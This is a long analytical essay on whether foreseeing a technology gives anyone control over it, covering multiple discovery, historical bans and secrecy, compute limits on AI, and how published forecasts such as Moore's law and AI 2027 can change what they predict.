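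Forecasts may be more useful for showing officials where they disagree than for giving them slightly more accurate predictions. *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, a post on LessWrong, argues that officials care little about a 2 percent gain in accuracy but benefit from discovering that two people in the same meeting have forecasts 40 percentage points apart, which words like "likely" can hide. Suppose one official thinks a milestone has a 20 percent chance of arriving after an imposed pause, and another thinks the chance is 60 percent. If each gives separate forecasts for fast and slow progress, they can find out whether they disagree about the pace of AI or about how well a pause would work. Better measurements of AI progress could help settle a disagreement about the pace, but would do little to settle whether companies would comply with a pause.

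## Whether technologies arrive regardless of who foresees them

Foresight gives control over a technology only if someone's actions could change how it develops. Technological determinists doubt that they could, because they think physics and economic incentives largely fix which technologies a civilisation develops, and in what order. Much of their evidence is multiple discovery, in which several people independently invent the same thing. On 14 February 1876, for example, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. If either inventor had given up, the world would still have had the telephone, probably with little delay.

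Two essays draw different lessons from multiple discovery. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, argues that people who foresee a technology rarely profit from it, though their foresight can help society. The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argue that AI will replace human labour whatever anyone decides.

### Right about the technology, wrong about the year

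Stewart Brand visited the MIT Media Lab in the 1980s and described its researchers' projects and predictions in a 1988 book. Branwen read the book about three decades later, and in *Timing Technology* he finds the predictions remarkably accurate, with much of the book resembling ordinary life in the 1990s and 2000s. The researchers recognized early how important pocket-sized computers would be. Yet few of the people in the book became rich, and most of the money from smartphones went to Apple and Google, which entered the market late.

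This is a reader's impression. Branwen didn't count the predictions that failed, and a reader thirty years later will recognise a smartphone more easily than a device nobody built. But his argument requires only that the Media Lab's correct predictions were not enough to make money.

He attributes this to the difficulty of timing. A forecaster who knows a technology is coming usually gets the date wrong by years. Often the only way to act on the forecast is to found a company, which fails if the technology isn't ready. Waiting for clear proof doesn't help, because other founders keep trying, and one of them will happen to start at the right moment and take most of the market.

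One of his examples is virtual reality, which people foresaw in the 1950s. Jaron Lanier, who worked on early consumer versions, says the sensors, displays and batteries cost too much. No virtual-reality project could have solved that alone. Researchers had known about the problems for decades, but they had little reason to tell their funders to wait 20 years. In 2014 Facebook paid $2.3 billion for Oculus, a headset maker that had started at the right time.

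To see why timing matters so much, suppose a founder's estimate of the right moment has a typical error of three years, and a start-up succeeds only if it launches within six months of that moment. The founder has a 13 percent chance of success. A fund that backs ten start-ups, one for each year of the decade around the same estimate, has a 90 percent chance that one succeeds. If a success returns 20 times the cost of a start-up, the founder's average return is higher, at 2.6 times the money invested compared with 1.8 times for the fund. But the founder has an 87 percent chance of losing everything and can probably afford to try only once or twice.

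Outside investors can also foresee a technology's success without knowing how to profit from it. There were 272 car companies in 1909, and two of the three that became the most successful later went bankrupt. Someone who knew in 2000 that social networks would create a $10 billion fortune by 2010 had no obvious share to buy.

One of Branwen's own examples counts against his argument. Palmer Luckey, who founded Oculus in 2012, says that someone could have built its headset for about $500 in mid-2008, but that nobody was paying attention. If he is right, nobody used the opportunity for about four years, although Branwen's argument implies that other founders should have taken it almost at once. Someone who watched component prices closely could have brought good virtual reality forward by several years.

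### Spreading the attempts

Branwen's remedy comes from a statistics problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who plays only the machine that has paid best so far may miss a better one. In Thompson sampling, one of the simplest good solutions, the gambler chooses each machine with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the best.

Suppose a funder compares an idea that has failed $n$ times, with no successes, to a completely new one. The funder begins by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely for both. The probability that the old idea is the better one is then

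$$\frac{1}{n+2},$$

which is also what Laplace's rule of succession gives for its success rate. After ten failures the funder should still choose the old idea one time in 12, and after 100 failures one time in 102. The funder never abandons it completely.

Conditions also change, and an idea that failed for lack of cheap components may work later. If there is a 10 percent chance that the ten old failures are no longer relevant, the probability that the old idea is better rises to $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{12}$, or one in eight. A forecast can be wrong by several years and still be useful. A funder can use Moore's law to estimate when to look again at ideas that once needed too much computing power.

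That is why Branwen thinks foresight helps society more than the individual. A government agency or a large fund can spread its attempts, retry ideas that failed before, and survive being early. Over-optimistic founders do some of this exploring at their own expense, and the public gets most of the benefit when one succeeds. Branwen suggests that Charles Babbage, who failed to build a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, should have aimed only to show that a programmable machine was possible and to identify what was holding it back. Governments could then have worked on faster components.

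The remedy suits technologies that people welcome and whose failure does little harm. It doesn't help anyone who wants to delay a technology. If many people keep trying, the technology will arrive almost as soon as it is possible, whether or not anyone is ready for it.

### Early bets on AI

OpenAI's early history fits Branwen's account fairly well. Drago's *Technocalvinism* notes that OpenAI began as a nonprofit, with a billion dollars from donors who did not expect a return, and that most people there didn't expect ChatGPT to succeed. Google had published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, but OpenAI made the first hugely popular product from it. Several other companies that bet early on large models didn't last as independent rivals. In 2024 Inflection, Adept and Character.AI lost founders to Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

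His account fits less well once developers had scaling laws, which let them test the idea on small models before paying for a large one. The bet no longer had to be all or nothing. The first company didn't take the whole market either. Anthropic started in 2021, more than five years after OpenAI, and became one of its main rivals.

Investors could also buy shares in a supplier, which let them profit from an AI boom without knowing which AI company would win, but they had to choose the right supplier. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, Nvidia's share price rose about ninefold while Intel's fell by about a quarter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a forecast of very fast AI progress in June 2024 and then started a hedge fund based on it, which gained 47 percent after fees in the first half of 2025. Half a year is too short to separate skill from luck, and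 people remember these cases because of how they turned out. Still, some of the people who acted on a correct AI forecast have clearly made a lot of money.

Profit is not control, however. A shareholder who foresaw the boom had almost no influence over what Nvidia's customers built with its chips.

### Simultaneous invention

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes a much stronger claim than Branwen does. It compares humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, so they benefit if engineers believe that someone will automate all work anyway. Drago, who wrote one of the longest replies, also has an interest, since he co-founded a company that builds AI to help people stay economically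 useful.

Their first premise is that inventions follow soon after their prerequisites. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on different continents. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

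A simple model shows what these cases imply about control. Suppose $k$ teams work independently on an invention, each with a constant chance of success per year, and a team working alone would take $T$ years on average. The average wait for the first success is $T/k$ years, and it rises to $T/(k-1)$ if one team stops. The table uses $T = 10$.

| Teams | Average wait | Extra delay if one team stops | Extra delay if every team works at half speed |
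|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| 5 | 2 years | 6 months | 2 years |
| 10 | 1 year | About 6 weeks | 1 year |

If one of ten teams gives up for moral reasons, the invention arrives about six weeks later. A rule that halves every team's speed still doubles the wait. Multiple discovery is therefore good evidence that a single inventor has little control, but not that a government or a group of governments has little control.

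Drago gives examples of inventions that did not recur for many centuries. The ancient Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. People also lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. These cases show that invention can depend on very few people. But they come from periods with few inventors and poor communication, and modern AI is much closer to the bottom row of the table.

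### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, realised in 1933 that if an atom hit by one neutron gave off two, it could start a chain reaction of enormous power. The historian Spencer Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* how Szilard tried to control the idea. Szilard took out a patent and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only among laboratories in a few friendly countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the versions he was considering then.

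In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium atoms could split. By mid-March, groups in New York and Paris had independently found that splitting them releases neutrons, which made a chain reaction look possible. Szilard's colleagues in New York reluctantly delayed publication, and leading physicists in Britain and Washington agreed to cooperate. But the Paris group, under Frédéric Joliot, refused. In April it published an estimate of how many neutrons each split releases, and scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments about what this could mean.

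Weart found that only those two groups were doing the experiment, so the discovery may have been easier to hold back than it looks. But the French, like Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist in New York, believed that laboratories everywhere were working on it. They published partly because they mistakenly thought the discovery would come out anyway, and they expected to lose credit and funding if others published first. An inaccurate news report that a Washington group had already announced the same result helped convince them that it was too late for secrecy.

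Secrecy worked much better in 1940. Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Szilard wanted the result kept secret, and the head of their group eventually asked Fermi not to publish. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's absorption and turned to heavy hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded a physicist at Princeton to withhold a paper on the element now called plutonium, which turned out to be the easiest route to a bomb.

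By that summer a committee of physicists was screening American papers on uranium before publication. Its task was easier than Szilard's had been a year earlier because journal editors cooperated, authors could expect credit for the original date of their work, and the German army was defeating France.

Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war, but this is hard to know because the German project had other problems. Secrecy probably influenced who built a bomb first, and perhaps when, but not whether anyone would. Szilard also used his foresight to hasten the bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), he wrote the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that encouraged the United States to begin building one.

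### Isolated civilisations and the pressure of competition

Barnett and colleagues find further evidence in societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigated farming, cities laid out in grids, currency, bureaucracies and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that problems often have only one efficient solution.

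Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built a road more than sixty miles long but had no wheeled vehicles, and the Incas loaded goods onto llamas without harnessing them to carts. He also objects that determinists can explain away any such gap by saying the technology would have come eventually, which makes their claim impossible to disprove.

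Both sides can choose examples that suit them, so the dates of independent inventions are more informative. People in Mesopotamia were writing by about 3200 BC, roughly two thousand years before anyone in Mexico. Civilisations can therefore develop the same technologies millennia apart. This may support the view that advanced AI will come eventually, but it can't show that nobody could delay it from 2027 to 2047.

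Allan Dafoe, who wrote a thesis on technological determinism and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argues that societies converge partly because they compete militarily and economically. Technology opens a door, he told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025, and this competition "forces us through". A society can ignore a useful technology until a rival adopts it and becomes richer or stronger. It then has to follow or lose resources to the rival.

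Japan is his main example. Its rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan went without firearms for about 200 years. In 1853 an American fleet arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan began to modernise as fast as it could.

This theory explains why some bans fail and others last. Japan could refuse guns for two centuries because it was an island and distant powers left it alone. Leading AI companies and countries are not isolated in this way, so the theory predicts that one of them acting alone could refuse a useful AI technology only briefly. An agreement that covered all the serious competitors would remove much of the pressure to adopt it.

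### Failed bans and successful ones

The Mechanize essay lists several failed attempts to restrict technologies. Catholic monarchies censored printers but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. Many countries developed nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop their spread.

Most of these cases concern the spread of a technology that already existed, and some of the bans had more effect than the essay suggests. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though many more could build them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

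Encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, supports the essay's argument better. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. It also promoted the Clipper Chip, a device that would have let officials unscramble messages. Barnett and colleagues note that these efforts collapsed within five years, as encryption software spread across the internet. Anyone could copy the software at almost no cost, and programmers in other countries could write their own.

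Even so, the export rules changed the form of the technology for a while. American companies sold foreign customers web browsers with encryption keys short enough for an attacker to guess. In 2015, long after the government had relaxed the rules, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys. The rules did not keep strong encryption from foreigners, but they made many people's communications less secure for years.

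Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Lawmakers foresaw human cloning and acted before it happened. Within a year the Council of Europe had opened a treaty against it for signature, and many countries have since banned it. Nearly thirty years later there is no confirmed case of a cloned human.

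According to the essay, cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country much of an advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. This is plausible, but cloning was also dangerous (Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts), and few people wanted it. A ban on something with little demand is a weak precedent for restricting AI, which companies expect to be extremely profitable within years. Still, cloning shows that a ban can last for decades, and a delay that long would be enormous compared with the AI timelines people now debate.

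### Ozone and the supply of substitutes

The last premise is that AI has no substitute. Barnett and colleagues argue that people could restrict nuclear power because they had coal, oil and gas. Nothing else could do the work of AI that performs every job, they say, so a country without it would fall far behind.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, seem to support the rule that people give up only what they can easily replace. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. They also called for a boycott, according to IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025). In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFC production. Ravishankara, Velders and colleagues (2021) call it arguably the most successful global environmental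 treaty in history. The usual explanation is that governments could agree because companies already had substitutes.

Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, argues that the treaty itself led to much of the research on CFC substitutes. The study compares these substitutes with molecules that have similar uses but no connection to ozone. In a 2021 version, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 percent after the signing, relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles rose by 500 percent.

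DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had already identified the leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, Dialogue Earth reports. A summary of Dugoua's research therefore overstates the treaty's role when it says the treaty led to almost all of the science and innovation on substitutes. But knowing which molecule might work is very different from being able to make and use it cheaply in millions of refrigerators. MIT Technology Review credits the treaty's clear timetable with letting companies plan for a market in alternatives.

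The ozone case therefore weakens the essay's rule, because whether a technology has a good substitute depends partly on whether governments restrict it. Drago makes the same argument about renewable energy, which could not compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors had spent years supporting it.

He hopes AI designed to assist people could similarly substitute for AI that replaces them. This is harder than replacing CFCs, because a new refrigerant only had to cool as well as the old one, while an assistant that needs a human will usually cost more than a system that can do the whole job alone. The essay compares giving a cleaner a better vacuum with building a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms. People may still choose assistants where they want a human involved or where automatic systems are unreliable. Elsewhere, assistants would probably need a permanent rule to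 protect them, as Medicare's payment policy has protected radiologists.

Molina and Rowland's foresight was also more useful than Szilard's because it implied a remedy. If CFCs destroy ozone, making fewer of them protects it. A forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 does not indicate what to do about it.

### Delay is control over timing

Barnett and colleagues write that barriers "will only delay the inevitable", and that delaying or regulating a transformative technology may be possible. That is a large concession, because control over timing may be the most important kind of control over AI. Even if the essay's argument is correct, it is no objection to the slowdowns that AI company leaders proposed in 2026, which are meant to gain time, not to stop AI permanently.

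The concession also conflicts with the essay's claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. Suppose fully autonomous AI would take three years to develop and a reliable way to supervise it would take five. If governments delay autonomous AI by three years without slowing research on supervision, the supervision method will be ready first.

The rest of the essay assumes that people can change the timing. Barnett and colleagues say that delay would be a mistake because automation could bring medical cures that extend billions of lives. That argument makes sense only if delay is possible. They also invite engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". If those engineers can bring full automation forward by a year, they can also let it come a year later by working on something else.

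*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technological determinist, argues that even if an outcome is fixed, there is still a lot to decide about when and how it happens. It returns to the image of the stream, pointing out that water runs downhill but some of it stays in lakes and glaciers for a very long time. It also compares how British colonies became independent. Britain was probably going to lose them all, but Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

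Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that the essay treats humanity's poor coordination as permanent. People might build better ways to make decisions together, perhaps with the help of AI, and then have choices they lack today. Nobody knows whether they will, but doing so would take time, which is another reason to care about delay.

Delaying a technology is worthwhile only if people use the extra time, and delay has drawbacks. *Water Above the Ocean* predicts that efforts to hold back self-driving cars will lead to more deaths. If one country slows down alone, it may mainly change which country develops the technology first.

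Deliberately changing the order in which technologies arrive requires even more foresight. Dafoe thinks the idea is important and gives the example of seat belts, which people could have invented before cars, but he doubts that it is often practical. Someone has to identify two workable paths, and finding even one is hard enough that companies pay well for it. They then have to predict the consequences of each path, including the further technologies it leads to. A forecaster who can predict the date of a milestone to within a year may be unable to do either.

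### Whether predictable technologies are harder to steer

Competition can make a technology's arrival date easier to predict but harder for any one team to influence. In the model of independent teams, the standard deviation of the arrival date equals the average wait, so it falls from five years with two teams to one year with ten. The delay from stopping one team also falls, from five years to six weeks.

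Dafoe sees a similar pattern in the history of AI. Researchers understood important ideas about neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Once computing was cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so somebody would soon have made the breakthrough. The price of computing made the date of the breakthrough fairly predictable, and no individual could have changed it by much.

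He thinks scholars disagree about determinism partly because they study different scales. Those who look closely at one laboratory or company see people making choices, while those who study centuries see trends that nobody chose. Both can be right. In Szilard's case, a few people decided what to publish in 1939 and 1940, but physicists in several countries were close enough to the same discoveries that none of them could have kept nuclear weapons from ever existing.

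Predictability can have other causes, though, and some of them make developments easier to control. Scientists could predict damage to the ozone layer because they understood its chemistry. A small number of companies made the chemicals responsible, and DuPont alone had a quarter of the market. An AI developer can predict the loss of its next model partly because it decides how much computing power to use.

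AI progress as a whole is somewhere in between. Several companies and countries are competing, so it is hard for any one of them to hold progress back. But they all need large numbers of advanced chips, which few firms can make. A limit on chips would slow every team at once, and it would be much harder to evade than the rules on encryption software because chips, unlike software, can't be copied over the internet.

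Such a limit would become less effective as better algorithms reduced the computing power that a milestone requires. Suppose a limit holds developers to $1/m$ of the computing power they would need today, and algorithms become $r$ times as efficient each year. The limit delays the milestone by

$$\frac{\ln m}{\ln r}$$

years. If developers have a hundredth of what they need, the delay is 4.2 years when efficiency triples each year, as Alexander estimates, and 17.6 years at Cotra's 30 percent. A limit would probably slow the algorithms too, because researchers need chips to test them, while AI that does research could speed them up. A government deciding whether a limit is worth its cost would therefore need a forecast of algorithmic progress more than a date for the milestone.

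## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Forecasters can also influence a technology by publishing forecasts that other people act on. Investors who read that superhuman AI will arrive in 2027 may invest more in AI, and officials who read the same thing may restrict its development. The date of an AI milestone, unlike that of an eclipse, depends partly on how readers respond to the forecast.

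The sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. By his definition, which *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) quotes, it starts as a false belief and leads to behaviour that makes the belief true. In his main example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. A self-defeating prophecy instead prevents what it predicts. For example, if a traffic service reports that a road is clear, drivers may switch to it and cause a jam.

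The philosopher Karl Popper used the name "Oedipus effect" for a prediction's influence on the predicted event, whether the prediction helps to cause the event or to prevent it. In the Greek myth, a king hears that his son will kill him and abandons the baby. The son therefore grows up without knowing his father, and kills him when they meet.

### Whether a public forecast can be accurate

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon in work on elections, showed in response that a forecaster can, in principle, allow for people's reactions in advance and publish a number that is still right after everyone has read it (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*).

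Let $p$ be the published probability of an event and $f(p)$ the event's actual probability once people have reacted. The forecast is accurate if

$$f(p)=p,$$

and mathematicians call such a $p$ a fixed point. At least one exists whenever $f$ is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome's probability jump.

The proof can be drawn in a square. The forecast runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom, and the resulting probability runs from 0 to 1 up the side. Accurate forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Any line for $f$ starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If the line is unbroken, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, so at least one forecast is accurate.

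Suppose an AI milestone has an 80 percent chance of arriving by a certain date if the published forecast is zero. Higher forecasts alarm governments, and each added percentage point lowers the chance by 0.6 points, so a published forecast of $p$ makes the chance $f(p)=0.8-0.6p$. Publishing 80 percent is wrong because the chance falls to 32 percent. Publishing 32 percent is also wrong because the chance is then 61 percent. The only accurate forecast is 50 percent, the solution to $p=0.8-0.6p$.

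Now suppose the milestone requires many companies to invest at once, and each will invest only if the forecast is at least 50 percent. The chance of reaching the milestone is 10 percent if they stay out and 90 percent if they invest. Forecasts of 10 and 90 percent are then both accurate, even though $f$ jumps. (Continuity guarantees an accurate forecast, but one can exist without it.) The forecaster can't work out which number to publish by studying AI further, because their choice determines whether the companies invest, which makes either number accurate. Scoring rules don't help either, since both forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.09.

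If the jump goes the other way, no public forecast is accurate. Governments might ban the work once the forecast reaches 50 percent, so that the development has a 90 percent chance of happening if the forecast is below 50 percent and a 10 percent chance if it is 50 percent or higher. This is a milder version of the earlier Covid-19 example, and the forecaster can again avoid the problem by giving separate forecasts for a ban and no ban.

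Another way out is to partly randomise the forecasts, though this is nearly useless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can always pass a chosen set of calibration tests this way, however abruptly people react. In this example, the forecaster could toss a coin and publish either 49.9 or 50.1 percent. The event would follow 90 percent of the lower forecasts and 10 percent of the higher ones, or half of them overall. Anyone who rounded both numbers to 50 percent would find perfect calibration but learn nothing about whether the event was coming.

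Some critics think the 1954 result rarely applies because social reactions are seldom continuous, according to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023). Parliaments, for instance, either pass a ban or don't. But a forecaster rarely knows which forecast would trigger one. If the trigger is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent, then as far as the forecaster can tell, the chance of the milestone falls smoothly from 90 to 10 percent as the forecast rises through that range, and a forecast of 50 percent is accurate again. A more serious difficulty is that the proof shows only that an accurate forecast exists. To find it, the forecaster has to know how people will react.

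### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning, where developers use predictions to make decisions about people. The paper calls predictions that affect their own targets "performative". For example, a bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

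A forecast that affects its own outcome can be judged by two standards, stability and optimality. A forecast is stable if it is the best one for the outcomes that follow from publishing it, so someone who looks only at those outcomes has no reason to change it. For a single probability under the Brier score, a stable forecast is a fixed point, where the published probability equals the event's probability after publication. A forecast is optimal if no other forecast would score better when each is scored on the outcomes that follow from publishing it.

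The two can be as far apart as possible. Suppose people tend to make a forecast come true, with $f(p)=0.1+0.8p$.

| Published forecast | Actual chance | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The only accurate forecast, 50 percent, gets the worst score of any possible forecast. Forecasts of 0 or 100 percent are off by ten percentage points, but they make the event much easier to predict, so they score better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between improving a score by finding out how the world is, which they call learning, and improving it by making the world more predictable, which they call steering.

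Proper scoring rules reward honesty only when forecasts don't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that when people's reactions vary smoothly with the forecast, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it is at the edge of the scale. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. A sponsor who pays for accuracy may therefore give forecasters an incentive to manipulate events.

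If the same kind of event happens many times, a forecaster can look for a stable forecast by publishing a probability, seeing how often the event follows, and publishing that frequency next. The example below starts at 80 percent.

| How people react | First forecast | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(p)=0.8-0.6p$ | 80% | 32% | 61% | 44% | 54% |
| $f(p)=0.1+0.8p$ | 80% | 74% | 69% | 65% | 62% |
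| Chance jumps from 10% to 90% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance jumps from 90% to 10% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Perdomo and colleagues give a condition under which repeated updating always converges on a single stable forecast. For a probability scored with the Brier score, the condition is that the outcome's probability changes by less than the forecast does. In the first row, the outcome's probability changes by 0.6 times as much as the forecast, so the forecast's distance from 50 percent shrinks from 30 points to 18, then 11, then 6. If the two changed by the same amount, with $f(p)=1-p$, the forecasts would alternate between 80 and 20 percent forever.

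Forecasts can converge on a bad result. The second row slowly approaches 50 percent, which has the worst score available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes this kind of case, in which the usual updating methods settle on the worst-scoring forecast and forecasters can never tell from the data that a better one exists.

A newspaper's first forecast can also determine where its later forecasts settle. Oesterheld and colleagues give a smooth version of Merton's bank, in which a newspaper's forecast of a bank run can be accurate at 10, 60 or 90 percent. By their formula, a newspaper that starts at 55 percent and keeps updating will drift down to 10, and one that starts at 65 will drift up to 90.

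The first superhuman AI researcher can arrive only once, so nobody can count how often its arrival follows a given forecast. The nearest equivalent to repeated trials is to revise a forecast every few months, as the AI Futures Project does. But new models come out between revisions, which makes their effect hard to separate from that of the last forecast.

### Moore's law became a plan

The best-documented case of a technology forecast that helped fulfil itself is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Sarma and colleagues describe how the chip industry turned this observation into a shared schedule. By 1994 the Semiconductor Industry Association was using Moore's law as the baseline for its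 technology roadmaps, which let companies, investors and governments plan research together.

A schedule helps because no company can make a new generation of chips alone. It needs new machines, materials and design software from other firms, and each of those firms will spend heavily only if it expects the rest to be ready at about the same time. This resembles the earlier example in which forecasts of 10 and 90 percent were both accurate. Moore also said that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind their rivals if they didn't keep pace with it.

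Moore's testimony and the roadmaps are good evidence that the forecast affected what companies did, but they don't show how much slower progress would have been without it. Chips had already been improving rapidly for almost 30 years when the 1994 roadmap came out, although companies had known about Moore's forecast for most of that time. A shared target also couldn't remove physical limits. In 2015 Intel's chief executive said the company's pace had slowed to about two and a half years.

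### What AI forecasts have changed

Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI forecasts have similar effects, but do not measure them. Optimistic forecasts may speed up development by attracting money and talent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent.

Some people have invested on the basis of AI forecasts, for example through Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund. But a fund that buys existing shares mostly pays other shareholders, so it does little to fund data centres directly. To show that forecasts sped up AI, someone would have to estimate how much less money developers would have raised without them. That is difficult because rapid progress leads to both earlier forecasts and more investment, so the two would occur together even if no investor had read a forecast.

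Several economists have argued that currency crises can be self-fulfilling, because investors who expect a currency to fall sell it, which pushes it down. But *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) quotes a warning from Paul Krugman that it is very hard to tell a crisis that need not have happened from one that reasonable worries had made inevitable. He thought researchers had overstated the case for self-fulfilling crises in the 1990s.

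*AI 2027* is the best test so far of whether an AI forecast can reach people with power. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and his colleagues reported that almost a million people visited its website within weeks, and that team members gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for a podcast, and the transcript was published as *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Vice President JD Vance later told Douthat on the same podcast that he had read the paper.

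Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a critique on LessWrong, quotes the exchange and treats it as a complete failure for anyone who hoped AI 2027 would make officials take a pause seriously. Another reader replied that American officials had wanted to beat China for over a decade, so it was an achievement that Vance didn't immediately reject a pause.

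The second reading is fairer to Vance's answer, but neither reading shows what he would have said if he had never heard of *AI 2027*. The documented effect is that the scenario got the attention of a very senior official, and whether it changed any decision is conjecture.

Critics also worry that such forecasts encourage a race. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that *AI 2027* made frightening outcomes more likely by presenting them as unavoidable and obscuring the points at which people could act. Gwern Branwen's *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* raises the possibility that countries that race because they fear a rival will create the race they wanted to avoid.

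A forecast of a race between two governments could plausibly be self-fulfilling if each would hold back unless it expected the other to race. A forecast of restraint could be self-fulfilling for the same reason. Something similar happened in 1939, when physicists in Paris published their work on uranium partly because they wrongly believed others were about to publish the same discovery.

But there is little evidence that *AI 2027* had this effect on governments. Politicians could draw on fears of China and of uncontrolled AI without any new forecast. The United States had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. In June 2025, two months after the scenario came out, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi told a House hearing that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI. He illustrated the danger of rogue AI with a clip from *The Matrix*, a 1999 film (U.S. Congress,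 2025).

It is just as hard to show that forecasts have led people to slow AI development. The company leaders who proposed slowing AI in 2026 had seen forecasts of superhuman AI, but they had also seen their own unreleased models, which may have prompted the proposal instead.

### Influence without control

Forecasters who influence events control them only if they can tell which way the influence will go. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives two simple models of how people might react. Let $q$ be the chance of an event if nobody publishes a forecast and $p$ the published forecast. In the first model, the chance drifts towards the forecast, as it may when people expect inflation and raise their prices:

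$$f(p)=\alpha p+(1-\alpha)q,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the effect. In the second, a confident forecast makes the event less certain. Voters may stay at home, for example, if they read that their candidate is sure to win. The chance then moves towards 50 percent:

$$f(p)=0.5\,\psi+(1-\psi)q,\qquad \psi=4(p-0.5)^2.$$

Suppose a milestone has a 70 percent chance of arriving on time, and a forecaster who wants to prevent it publishes 90 percent as a warning. With $\alpha$ at 0.25, publication raises the chance to 75 percent under the first model and lowers it to 57 percent under the second. The forecaster influences the outcome either way, but would have done better not to publish if the first model is right. Past forecasts that nobody read cannot show which model applies, because the two differ only in how people respond to publication.

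An AI forecast can cause both reactions at once. The same date can persuade an investor to buy chips and an official to restrict them, and the net effect depends on who acts faster and does more. Even a single reader may see reasons both to speed up and to slow down. Vance, for example, did not rule out a pause, but he worried that China would not join it.

People also react to forecasts they have misread. Many readers of *AI 2027* mistook its most likely year for its median, so its influence came partly from a forecast it did not contain.

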